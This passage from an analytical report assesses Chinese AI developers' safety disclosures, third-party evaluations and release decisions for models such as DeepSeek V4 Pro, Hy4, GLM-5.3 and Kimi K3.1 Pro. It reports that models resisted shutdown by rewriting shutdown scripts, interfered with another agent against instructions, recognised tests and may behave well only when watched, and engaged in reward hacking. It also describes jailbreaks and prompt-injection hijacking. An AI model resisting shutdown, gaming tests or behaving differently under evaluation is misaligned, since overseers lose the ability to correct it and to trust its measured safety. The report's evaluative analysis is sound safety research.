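The registration rules make it unlikely that a developer would release a public chatbot without any testing for political content. Many of the 813 releases with no disclosure may therefore belong to model families that the developer tested heavily for banned topics. Tests of whether a model will help with pathogens are voluntary. Remler reported that refusals fell at Tencent and ByteDance, which suggests that some companies skipped these tests or ignored the results.

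DeepSeek is the best-known example of private testing. In 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that the company was evaluating its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. If the source is right, a count of published results would leave out tests that DeepSeek had run. But outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests were or whether DeepSeek has ever changed a model because of one.

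A company has reason to withhold its test questions and answers, which could help attackers, but it could still name the dangers it tested for, say who ran the tests and state whether the results affected the release. DeepSeek is generally open about its research, so its silence on frontier risks looks deliberate. It might fear bad publicity, think its tests are too crude to publish, or be wary of raising a sensitive subject without official approval.

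The company has since accepted some outside scrutiny. Thorbecke reported that it commissioned a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a Chinese safety group's findings on the company's latest model.

Late publication seems to be common among the few companies that publish safety results. Of the 31 releases with a matched result, 22 (71%) had none by launch. How much the delay matters depends on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can add safeguards or withdraw it after a bad result. With an open-weight model, users may still learn of a risk from a late result, but the developer can't use it to decide whether to release the model.

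A delay also leaves it unclear whether the developer tested the model before launch. It might have finished its tests by then and taken a month to write them up, or it might have started testing after the model was public. Publishing the test dates would settle this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### Tencent's system card for Hy4

Seven weeks after the SemiAnalysis count ended, Tencent launched its new flagship model, Hy4, with an 81-page system card that included evaluations of frontier risks by independent third parties. According to Thorbecke, no major Chinese AI company had done this before.

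Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November and said that the weights and system cards would follow "in the coming days". The model was already available that day on Tencent Cloud, on the third-party service OpenRouter and in several of Tencent's own apps, as 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！抢先实测操作微信、3D建模* (2026) reported. Tencent released the system card and the weights together on 20 November, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026).

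So the card was 16 days late for people who used Hy4 through Tencent's servers and on time for people who downloaded it. SemiAnalysis would have to decide which date counts as the launch before it could classify the model. Tencent's order is defensible because it published its evidence by the time it released the weights, which it could not undo. Publishing the card on 4 November would have been better, because outside researchers would have had two weeks to object before the weights became public.

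Tencent said that the card continued its practice of disclosing safety information when it releases a model. This seems inconsistent with the count, in which all nine companies together had published only nine safety results by launch. Tencent may have used a looser definition of disclosure that includes a paragraph on safety in a technical document.

凤凰网 described the card as covering Tencent's evaluation methods, the test results and the known risks. In its launch announcement, Tencent said its approach to responsible open release focused on cybersecurity and biological safety. *Red Lines* and the AI Safety Index had found almost no Chinese documentation in these two areas, so third-party results on them would fill a gap.

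Loss of control is also relevant to Hy4, because Tencent promotes the model's ability to help with AI research. 智东西 reported that Tencent had combined Hy4 with its research agent, Hyra 2.0, and used them to improve the software for training a smaller model of the same design, which raised training throughput by 20.1%. This is a modest form of AI improving AI, and people were presumably still choosing the goals and checking the results. But TC260 warns about accelerating self-improvement in its latest framework, and a risk assessment that covered only hacking and pathogens would leave that risk out.

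Neither Thorbecke nor 凤凰网 named the outside testers or mentioned a threshold that would have stopped the release. A tester that is paid by Tencent and needs the company's permission to publish is less independent than one that can report whatever it finds. Without a threshold, readers of the card can learn how Hy4 scored but not what score Tencent would have considered too dangerous. A safety framework would normally set such limits, but Tencent had not joined the Seoul commitments by the Paris summit.

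Tencent also released several versions of the model: the standard one that follows instructions, a compressed copy and the pretrained base model. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests only after pretraining, so a base model may answer questions that the finished one declines. Test results for the standard version would therefore be little help in judging the base model, which anyone can now download.

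Another of Tencent's precautions deals with this problem better. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the company limited the cybersecurity data it used in training to reduce the risk of misuse. Adding knowledge the model never learned is harder for users than removing its refusals. The limit may also have made the model less attractive to customers, because those who want help with programming often want help with security too. That makes it better evidence of sincere concern than the length of the card, though its value depends on how much data Tencent left out.

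### An exception so far

The Hy4 card barely changes the overall rate. If SemiAnalysis added the three versions and credited all of them with published results, the total would rise from 31 of 857 (3.6%) to 34 of 860 (4.0%).

However, the card matters more than three ordinary releases because it covers the flagship model of Tencent, one of China's largest AI developers. Rivals can no longer easily claim that outside testing or an 81-page document is impractical for a Chinese company. Thorbecke thought the pattern was already changing and also pointed to recent precautions at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. Those precautions may be valuable, but most are changes to the models or to how they were released. A company can add guardrails or hold back a model without publishing test results, so the precautions are only indirect evidence of greater disclosure.

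Tencent's motives are also open to question. The card appeared six weeks after Reuters reported the SemiAnalysis count on 9 October. Tencent may have wanted to avoid being counted in an embarrassing statistic, much as some developers seem to have restored their models' refusals after public benchmarks showed that the refusals were missing. But Tencent had probably started earlier, because six weeks is a short time to arrange outside tests and write 81 pages. It also had a commercial reason to look responsible, since it was offering Hy4 to foreign customers while American politicians were warning companies about Chinese models.

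It was also easier to be open about Hy4 than it would be about a world-leading model. According to 智东西, Tencent acknowledged a large gap between Hy4 and the best closed models. A developer in that position can expect fairly reassuring results on dangerous capabilities, and publishing them carries little risk. It would be more impressive if Tencent published a result that made customers hesitate, or delayed releasing the weights because of one.

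The next few flagship launches will be more informative than this one. If Tencent publishes a card the day it releases its next model to customers, and two or three rivals publish third-party results, the low historical rate will soon be a poor guide to current practice. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, which could make publication compulsory and these launches harder to interpret.

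## What outside tests of the models show about the stated aims

Outside testers can run a Chinese model themselves, often on their own computers, and see what it does without waiting for a law or a system card. The model's behaviour shows how far its developer achieved an aim, but it is only indirect evidence of whether the developer held that aim.

Test results can mislead analysts about a developer's aims in both directions. A developer may want its model to refuse all help with pathogens but lack the skill to make the refusals last. Another may not care about the problem and still release a fairly harmless model, because the model is too weak to help an attacker or because it learned to refuse from an American model's outputs. Tests reveal most about aims when they expose a fault that the developer could easily have found first, or when they cover several releases from one developer and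 show what it did after learning of a fault.

Testers measure three different properties:

- dangerous capability, such as whether a model could plan a cyberattack if it tried
- the tendency to cause harm, such as whether it deceives people or resists being shut down when it has the chance
- the strength of its safeguards, meaning how reliably it refuses dangerous requests, including from people who are trying to get round the refusals

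A model's low capability is poor evidence of its developer's good intentions. Chinese developers are trying to build the most capable models they can, so when a model can't carry out a cyberattack, the reason is usually that its developer hasn't caught up yet. Tencent is an exception, because it chose to limit the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training. A model's tendencies and safeguards are better evidence, because a developer has to work on them deliberately.

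### Concordia AI's risk monitor

In late 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It began with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Developers' own safety reports use different tests and are hard to compare, so Concordia AI runs the same benchmarks on all the models.

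The risk index combines a model's capability and safety scores in each domain. It is highest for models that are both capable and poorly protected, so it can rise even when a developer is making its models safer. As an invented example, suppose an index multiplies capability by the share of the safety score a model misses. A model that scores 40 for capability and 50 out of 100 for safety gets 40 × 0.5 = 20. If its successor scores 80 and 70, it gets 80 × 0.3 = 24, which is a fifth higher despite the better safety score.

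The first report found that, over a year, the highest risk index of any model rose in all four domains, by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. These figures are for the riskiest models in the world, so they don't show how risky a typical Chinese model is.

The trends for each model family are more useful. Risk stayed low in every domain for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. For DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax's models, risk in the cyber, biological and chemical domains spiked early and then declined. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. The worst loss-of-control results came from an American family, xAI's Grok.

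Newer models are usually more capable, so a falling index suggests that safety scores improved by more than enough to offset the added capability. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax therefore probably strengthened their safeguards against misuse in the year to late 2025, when no binding national rule explicitly covered these risks. The timing doesn't show why, but Remler attributed a similar recovery, in refusals of biological questions, to pressure from public benchmarks. His figures and Concordia AI's may share some test data, so they shouldn't count as separate findings.

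Weak safeguards were common across the industry. On one benchmark of harmful biological questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards. A Chinese company that failed these tests did about as badly as most other developers, so its failure is weaker evidence that it was unusually unconcerned about safety.

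In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its first-quarter results that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Developers may care more about misuse, which customers and government testers are more likely to notice. But misuse is also easier to fix. A developer can collect dangerous questions and train a model to refuse them, but nobody has an equally simple method for making a model honest or willing to accept correction. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning for loss of control. In its first report, only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on an honesty benchmark, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia's platform also includes American developers, so the stagnation can't show that Chinese companies are less interested in solving the problem.

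Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". More capable models could cause such a rise even if no developer relaxed its safeguards. If version 2.0 also introduced harder tests or a new formula, those changes would account for some of the rise.

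### The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek had reportedly been testing for frontier risks in private since at least 2025, and in 2026 it commissioned a test whose results outsiders could read. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, covers the August version of DeepSeek's flagship model. The assessment adds a fifth domain, harmful manipulation, to the platform's original four.

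The testers compared the model with its April version and with three rivals: Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They tested it with and without guardrails, meaning protections added around the model rather than refusals trained into it.

The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five domains. It could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work with both peaceful and harmful uses. It had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods.

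This is reassuring about the model but not about DeepSeek's aims. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had estimated that the April version's overall capabilities were about eight months behind the leading American models, but the benchmarks DeepSeek chose made the gap look like two months. DeepSeek is presenting its model as nearly level with the leaders, so it is not holding its capabilities back for safety.

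The results on tendencies and safeguards are more informative about DeepSeek's work, and they show that the August version was much safer than the April one. It was much less likely to try to persuade people on harmful topics, though it still did clearly worse on this than the other models. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe overall as the comparable open-weight models.

When testers adapted their attacks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. In 40% of relevant cases in shutdown tests, the model without guardrails rewrote the scripts that would have switched it off, compared with 12% when guardrails were on.

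Someone at DeepSeek was probably working on these problems, since safety gains this large are unlikely to happen by accident in under four months. Bad publicity could have been one reason. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, noted that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

The dependence on guardrails is harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's open releases, because anyone who downloads V4 Pro can run it without them. A developer that wanted protection to last after open release would concentrate on training the model itself to refuse harmful requests. The test results without guardrails suggest that DeepSeek either didn't do this or didn't succeed.

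### The separate test that Reuters reported

A month earlier, Reuters had reported that, 39% of the time, a DeepSeek model disabled software meant to shut it down. The report, which AsiaOne carried on 28 October, described work by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. That work was separate from Concordia AI's assessment and covered a different model, though the 39% figure makes the two easy to confuse.

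| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro 0813 | V4.1 Flash-1017 |
| DeepSeek's part | Paid for the work | Gave no money, free computing or special access |
| Shutdown tests, first condition | 40% resistance without guardrails | 39% resistance after a warning of shutdown |
| Shutdown tests, second condition | 12% with guardrails | 2% when told explicitly to allow shutdown |

The 40% and 39% figures don't confirm each other, because they come from different models tested under different conditions. Fangcun also had little time with V4.1 Flash-1017, which came out on 17 October. Its testing ran from 4 to 25 October, so it presumably spent the first two weeks on earlier versions.

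Fangcun's result, a drop from 39% to 2%, suggests that the model was not pursuing survival at all costs. The researchers attributed its behavior to a focus on finishing the task. In another long task, the model stopped a second AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. DeepSeek probably rewarded its models for completing tasks and didn't train them thoroughly enough on when to give way. A developer committed to human control would want a model to accept shutdown without a special instruction, and DeepSeek does not yet fully meet that standard.

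Concordia AI and Fangcun both found that the newer DeepSeek models were safer than older ones. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek, so its agreement makes it less likely that Concordia AI reported progress to please a client.

Fangcun has some ties to the industry, however. Stan reported that Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice, had tested Hy4 for Tencent before release, which identifies two of the testers behind Tencent's system card. Fangcun was therefore assessing DeepSeek in October and working with one of DeepSeek's competitors by November.

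### What DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI says that it and DeepSeek agreed the fee for the commission in advance, and that the fee didn't depend on the results. It also says that it designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the findings, and that DeepSeek could not review, change or veto them. This account comes from Concordia AI alone, since DeepSeek didn't respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment.

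The contents support the claim of independence. A client with a veto would probably have removed the 40% figure, or at least the warning that skilled attackers can get around the safeguards. DeepSeek also took a risk by giving up control, because it couldn't be sure how its model would do, though the risk was smaller if it had already run the public benchmarks itself.

A fixed fee removes the incentive to flatter the client in one report, but the evaluator still has an incentive to win the next contract. Concordia AI offers consulting and wants Chinese developers to cooperate on safety, so it could lose work and access if it became known for harsh reports. DeepSeek can also choose which models to submit and when. If it commissions tests only of models it expects to do well, the reports could give a misleading picture of its models overall, even if each report is accurate.

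Limited access was the more serious problem. Concordia AI tested the model by sending it requests through an ordinary interface and examining the answers, and did not study its internal workings. Such tests could not show what DeepSeek had found before launch, whether anyone there had objected to the release, or how the company supervises more advanced models it has not released. That information would be better evidence of DeepSeek's aims than the model's answers.

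The report also appeared more than three months after the August version, too late to affect that release, but it can influence the next one. If the next version accepts shutdown when run without guardrails, in tests that DeepSeek hasn't seen, the company will have improved the model's behavior as well as obtained a reassuring report.

Paying for the assessment still counts in DeepSeek's favour. No binding rule required it, and a company that only wanted to know how its models performed could have tested them internally and kept the results private. Publishing the findings gave critics evidence to use against DeepSeek, but it also gave foreign customers a reason to trust the company. Commissioning the assessment is therefore consistent with both a sincere aim and one stated to impress outsiders.

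### Models that recognise a test

In their DeepSeek assessments, Fangcun and Concordia AI each found that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. This evaluation awareness weakens both assessments, and more money or better contracts would not fix the problem. Concordia AI saw this awareness frequently in the tests that measure resistance to shutdown.

Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in fictional scenarios, based on a test by Anthropic, in which something threatens the model's goals or continued operation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that within a few months these models had gone from almost no awareness that they were being tested to nearly the American level. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80% for this awareness. DeepSeek's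 V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

A model that can tell when it is being tested may look safer than it is, because it may behave well only during tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model resists shutdown in 40% of the situations it believes are real and in 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10% of test scenarios, testers will measure a rate of 36.5%. If its successor has the same two rates of resistance but recognises 70% of test scenarios, they will measure 15.5%. The successor will appear much safer, although it behaves the same in real use.

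A test can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may play a rebellious machine if the story seems to call for one. The 40% figure for V4 Pro could therefore be too high or too low, and Concordia AI itself advised treating it with caution.

Better recognition of tests could also explain part of the improvement that both groups found in DeepSeek's models. Their agreement doesn't rule this out, since both groups' results came from models that often recognised the tests. The problem is smallest for capability, because recognising a test doesn't enable a model to exploit a vulnerability, though the model could deliberately do badly. Concordia AI also checked its logs for shortcuts and found some tendency for models to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment, which could make a model look more capable than it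 is.

Neo Research attributed the rise to a broader improvement in capabilities, and American models had shown the same behaviour earlier, so the findings don't imply that the companies taught their models to cheat. But the behaviour does make good test results weaker evidence that a developer has achieved its safety aims. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, pointed out that the developer's own tests have the same problem. A company could therefore sincerely but wrongly believe that its model accepts human control.

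Records of ordinary use would be better evidence, because a model is less likely to treat ordinary use as a test. Developers hold most of these records. Z.ai says it keeps logs of internal use, and a summary of them would be more useful than another high score on a familiar benchmark.

### CAICT's anonymous results

The Chinese government's closest equivalent to these testers is CAICT, which has run safety tests on Chinese models since April 2024. Companies register to take part, and CAICT tests their products, issues certificates and publishes the results, usually without the names.

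In July 2025 CAICT published an assessment of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

Readers can learn very little about any company from these totals alone. The two high-risk models could be all of DeepSeek's entries, half of Zhipu's or fewer than a quarter of Alibaba's. Zhipu's four models could have been the best or among the worst. At least five of Alibaba's nine models were at medium or high risk, since only four models overall did better than medium, but that may only reflect how many models Alibaba submitted.

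CAICT reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it, but didn't give the starting rate or name the model. Readers therefore can't tell whether harmful answers went from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%, or check whether the developer has fixed the fault.

Anonymity also removes the public pressure that, in Remler's view, had led developers to restore their models' refusals. Customers who want to avoid the two high-risk models can't identify them, and outside analysts can't compare a company's result with its pledge to test rigorously.

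CAICT has reasons not to name the models in its results. Companies take part voluntarily, and some might stay away if a bad result would appear under their names. A tester can also be more candid about an anonymous model, and CAICT did publish the two high-risk ratings. CAICT knows which models received them, and regulators may know too, so a company can face pressure that outsiders never see. But outsiders can learn almost nothing about each company's aims from anonymous results, which are better evidence of what the state knows about the industry.

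The tests that do name a model don't always concern severe harm. CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content risk. A good result on this test would show that DeepSeek could keep forbidden material out of R1's reasoning, which it has legal reasons to do anyway.

It is also hard to tell what the programme covers. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* said that the benchmark's first version tested for power-seeking and hostility to humanity, while the early 2025 update covered only hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). The newsletter withdrew its conclusion that the scope had shrunk after finding CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. Foreign assessors should therefore be slow to say that Chinese testers ignore a risk, since even a specialist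 who translates these documents missed a whole set of tests.

CAICT acknowledged in the preface to its January 2026 report that safety testing was getting harder. Its planned tests for deception and loss of control will have the same problem with evaluation awareness as Concordia AI's tests. If CAICT publishes the results without naming the developers, outsiders will learn whether Chinese models in general resist control, but not which developers are working to prevent it.

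### What government testers found in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Western government testers name the models they assess. One of their reports is directly relevant to a developer's promises because it covers Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments. CAISI concluded in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June 2026. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

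Z.ai's model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten long tasks that involved building working exploits, without stating a malicious purpose. The refusals show that Z.ai had put some effort into preventing misuse. The lack of refusals on the exploit tasks could be an oversight or a deliberate choice, because defenders also build exploits to prove that a vulnerability is real. Outsiders could have known which it was if Z.ai had published a safety framework.

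GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested but far more than the American ones. It did best at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. None of the publicly available attacks worked.

Z.ai's protection was strongest where its customers had most to lose, which fits a company that puts its customers' safety first. Z.ai sells mainly to businesses, and a business whose agent follows instructions in a stranger's email will complain or leave. The victims of a biological or cyber attack may have no connection to Z.ai. But commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because the company also did better than its Chinese rivals on biology.

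Z.ai had reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, hijacking or safeguards. Anyone who wanted to know about these risks had to rely on tests by a foreign government, which finished them three weeks after the weights became public.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so its tests excluded any filters that Z.ai adds to its own service. It tested the American models with the protections their developers provide to the public. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to Z.ai as an operator, but it is a fair test of the open-weight model Z.ai chose to release. CAISI also left the model's trained refusals in place. Users can remove these, so CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

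CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has its own interests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presented the faults of an earlier group of Chinese models as possible risks to American national security. Advocates of restrictions also use CAISI's reports. An article in Just Security that called for direct action to degrade China's AI developers drew on five CAISI reports since January 2025 and described Chinese safeguards as "consistently weak". The GLM-5.2 report doesn't fully support that description. CAISI found that the model had moderate resistance to jailbreaks and that attempts to get round its safeguards often produced less detailed answers. The inclusion of these findings suggests that CAISI wasn't only trying to discredit Chinese models.

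CAISI conducted its next test, of Moonshot's Kimi K3, with the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well behind the best American ones. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leaders, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

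Both agencies published on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights. Unlike Z.ai, Moonshot may therefore have had public evidence of weak safeguards while it could still postpone the release, which is irreversible. Its decision could show how much it cared about what the model would do for an attacker, which the test alone could not.

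## Release decisions, staffing and accounts from inside the companies

Moonshot went ahead with releasing the weights of Kimi K3. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) listed K3 as joint first among open models by late August, so the British and American findings about its safeguards delayed the release only briefly, if at all. But in August Z.ai held back the weights of a finished model for two weeks, and in October Moonshot released a successor to K3 that it had deliberately made worse at hacking.

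Decisions like these are better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than pledges, but only if the company gave something up and safety is the most likely reason. People who work at the companies could help explain the reasons, but few outsiders have reported talking to them, and what visitors heard in July 2026 was discouraging.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and at first let only trusted partners use it, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) reported that the company withheld the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws, and Z.ai wanted to strengthen its protections first. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, after what it described as two extra weeks of safety evaluation.

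The scores that Z.ai published make this explanation believable.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 |

The model improved moderately at finding vulnerabilities and enormously at exploiting them, which is the more dangerous skill. Z.ai wrote in the model's documentation that these abilities had developed faster than it expected. To notice that, the company must have been running the right tests before it released the weights. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher as saying that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

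It is less clear what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and users can remove it cheaply. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. GLM-5.3 was probably about as useful to a competent attacker on 28 August as it would have been on 14 August.

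Defenders may have gained more from the delay, because some of them could use the model first. Z.ai worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security firms, which used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 major software projects. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) called this red-teaming, but the vulnerabilities were in other people's software, including Android and Windows. The exercise showed how well the model could find flaws, but did not test whether it would refuse to help an attacker. The two-week delay also left little time to repair that many flaws.

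The licence is a weaker precaution. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, so the requirement wouldn't apply to criminals. The firms it covers are mostly large cloud companies, which could take customers from Z.ai's own service, so the condition may protect Z.ai's business more than the public.

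The delay was also good publicity. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release immediately advertises how capable it is, and Z.ai launched a code-scanning service the same day. But limiting access to trusted partners meant turning away paying customers for a while, and the new safeguards annoyed at least one user. In *More refusals than 5.2*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user complained that GLM-5.3's refusals were worded exactly like those of Anthropic's Claude. If so, some of the extra refusals may come from training on Claude's answers rather than from Z.ai's own work.

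Z.ai gave up little by taking this precaution, which also had little effect. But the company publicly linked a release date to a test result, which outsiders had not seen a Chinese developer do before.

### Moonshot removes hacking data

On 24 October Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding.

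Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, described in detail what Moonshot did about the model's hacking ability. Moonshot had found that the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as post-training increased. It traced this ability to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the tasks the model practised. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

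It then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. Both had to write working exploits for recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and succeeded if it made the program run arbitrary code. The version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%.

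The share of hacking tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but its success rate, which matters more to an attacker, fell by only about a tenth. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the released model was still better at hacking than K3, so Moonshot slowed the growth of this dangerous ability but did not reverse it.

The company justified the release by saying that it aims not to publish open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier" of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard is weak. An open model can add to the danger even when it is slightly less capable than closed ones, because its developer can't cut off a user who attacks someone. The standard also rises whenever a closed developer makes progress, so Moonshot could publish better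 and better tools for attackers without breaking its own rule. A safety framework of the kind promised at Seoul would set a level that doesn't depend on what rivals have released.

Even so, Moonshot's rule could stop a release if the company caught up with the leaders, and the alliance commitments contain no similar rule. Moonshot also published the 81% figure, which critics can use, when it could have announced only that it had removed the hacking data. That suggests it wanted more than praise, although the figure also advertises how capable the model is.

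Moonshot probably lost little by removing the data. It reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%), so the removal doesn't seem to have hurt ordinary programming much. The company had to pay for a comparison version and may have lost some customers who wanted help with security. Tencent, which limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training, accepted a similar tradeoff a few days later.

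### Export controls and American threats

Both companies had other reasons to be careful about releasing model weights in the second half of 2026. In July, the commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign downloads with Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance. Customers abroad could still have used the models as a service under those limits, OODA Loop reported. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggested that Beijing might later regulate open models in tiers based on their risk.

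For two weeks, Z.ai voluntarily did much of what the ministry was considering. It can't have been under an order to keep GLM-5.3's weights in China, because it later let anyone in the world download them. But it may have wanted to persuade officials that companies could manage their own releases without a ban. Officials also may not have been thinking about catastrophic risk at all. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference could not tell whether the talk of export controls came from worry about misaligned AI or from fear of losing Chinese know-how.

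China's published draft of new export controls can't have caused Moonshot's decision, although it came out only about a week before the launch of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot removed the data during training, which it must have begun well before then. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. It mentioned risks to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and was still open for public comment when the model came out. Moonshot might have known about the rule in advance, but if its main aim was to satisfy it, it is odd that the company told regulators the model could still exploit four out of five vulnerabilities.

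Moonshot also faced possible US sanctions. In July, about a week after K3 appeared, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of copying American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Removing hacking data leaves Moonshot's critics with one fewer argument for sanctions, though it doesn't answer the accusation of copying.

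Foreign sales give all the companies a reason to look safe. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of accounts the Asia Society published after July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) reported that Chinese labs earn little from text models in China and get a growing share of their revenue abroad. A foreign business deciding whether to use a Chinese model may want some evidence that its own regulators and customers won't object.

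These pressures don't rule out sincere concern, but they make the two release decisions weaker evidence of it than they would have been in 2024. Both decisions came in a year when Beijing and Washington were each threatening to restrict Chinese models.

### Alibaba's closed model and DeepSeek's work on cheating

Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Thorbecke included both among the signs that Chinese companies were becoming more serious about safety.

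Alibaba's decision to keep a model closed is poor evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. Lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that Alibaba's more closed approach to certain models was a business decision, not a technical or political one. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and if it gave away its best model, any other cloud company could sell access to it. The ministry's July consultation gave Alibaba a second reason unrelated to catastrophic risk. The decision would count as evidence of concern only if Alibaba named a test result that led to it, as Z.ai did.

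DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its success is measured, is harder to classify. For example, a coding agent rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might learn to rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing this behaviour in agents.

Reward hacking is relevant to loss of control. A model that has learned to pursue a score by any available means may also ignore instructions that interfere with that goal, and Fangcun attributed the shutdown resistance it found to a similar focus on finishing the task. But a developer with no interest in catastrophic risk would also work on reward hacking, because customers don't want an agent that fakes its results and a model that cheats during training learns less about the real task. DeepSeek may feel less pressure from customers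 than its rivals, since Graylin described it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. It still has enough reason to stop its models cheating, because it wants them to be capable.

### ByteDance's two departments

In 2026 ByteDance set up two departments that could each pass for an AI safety department in a headline. They do very different work.

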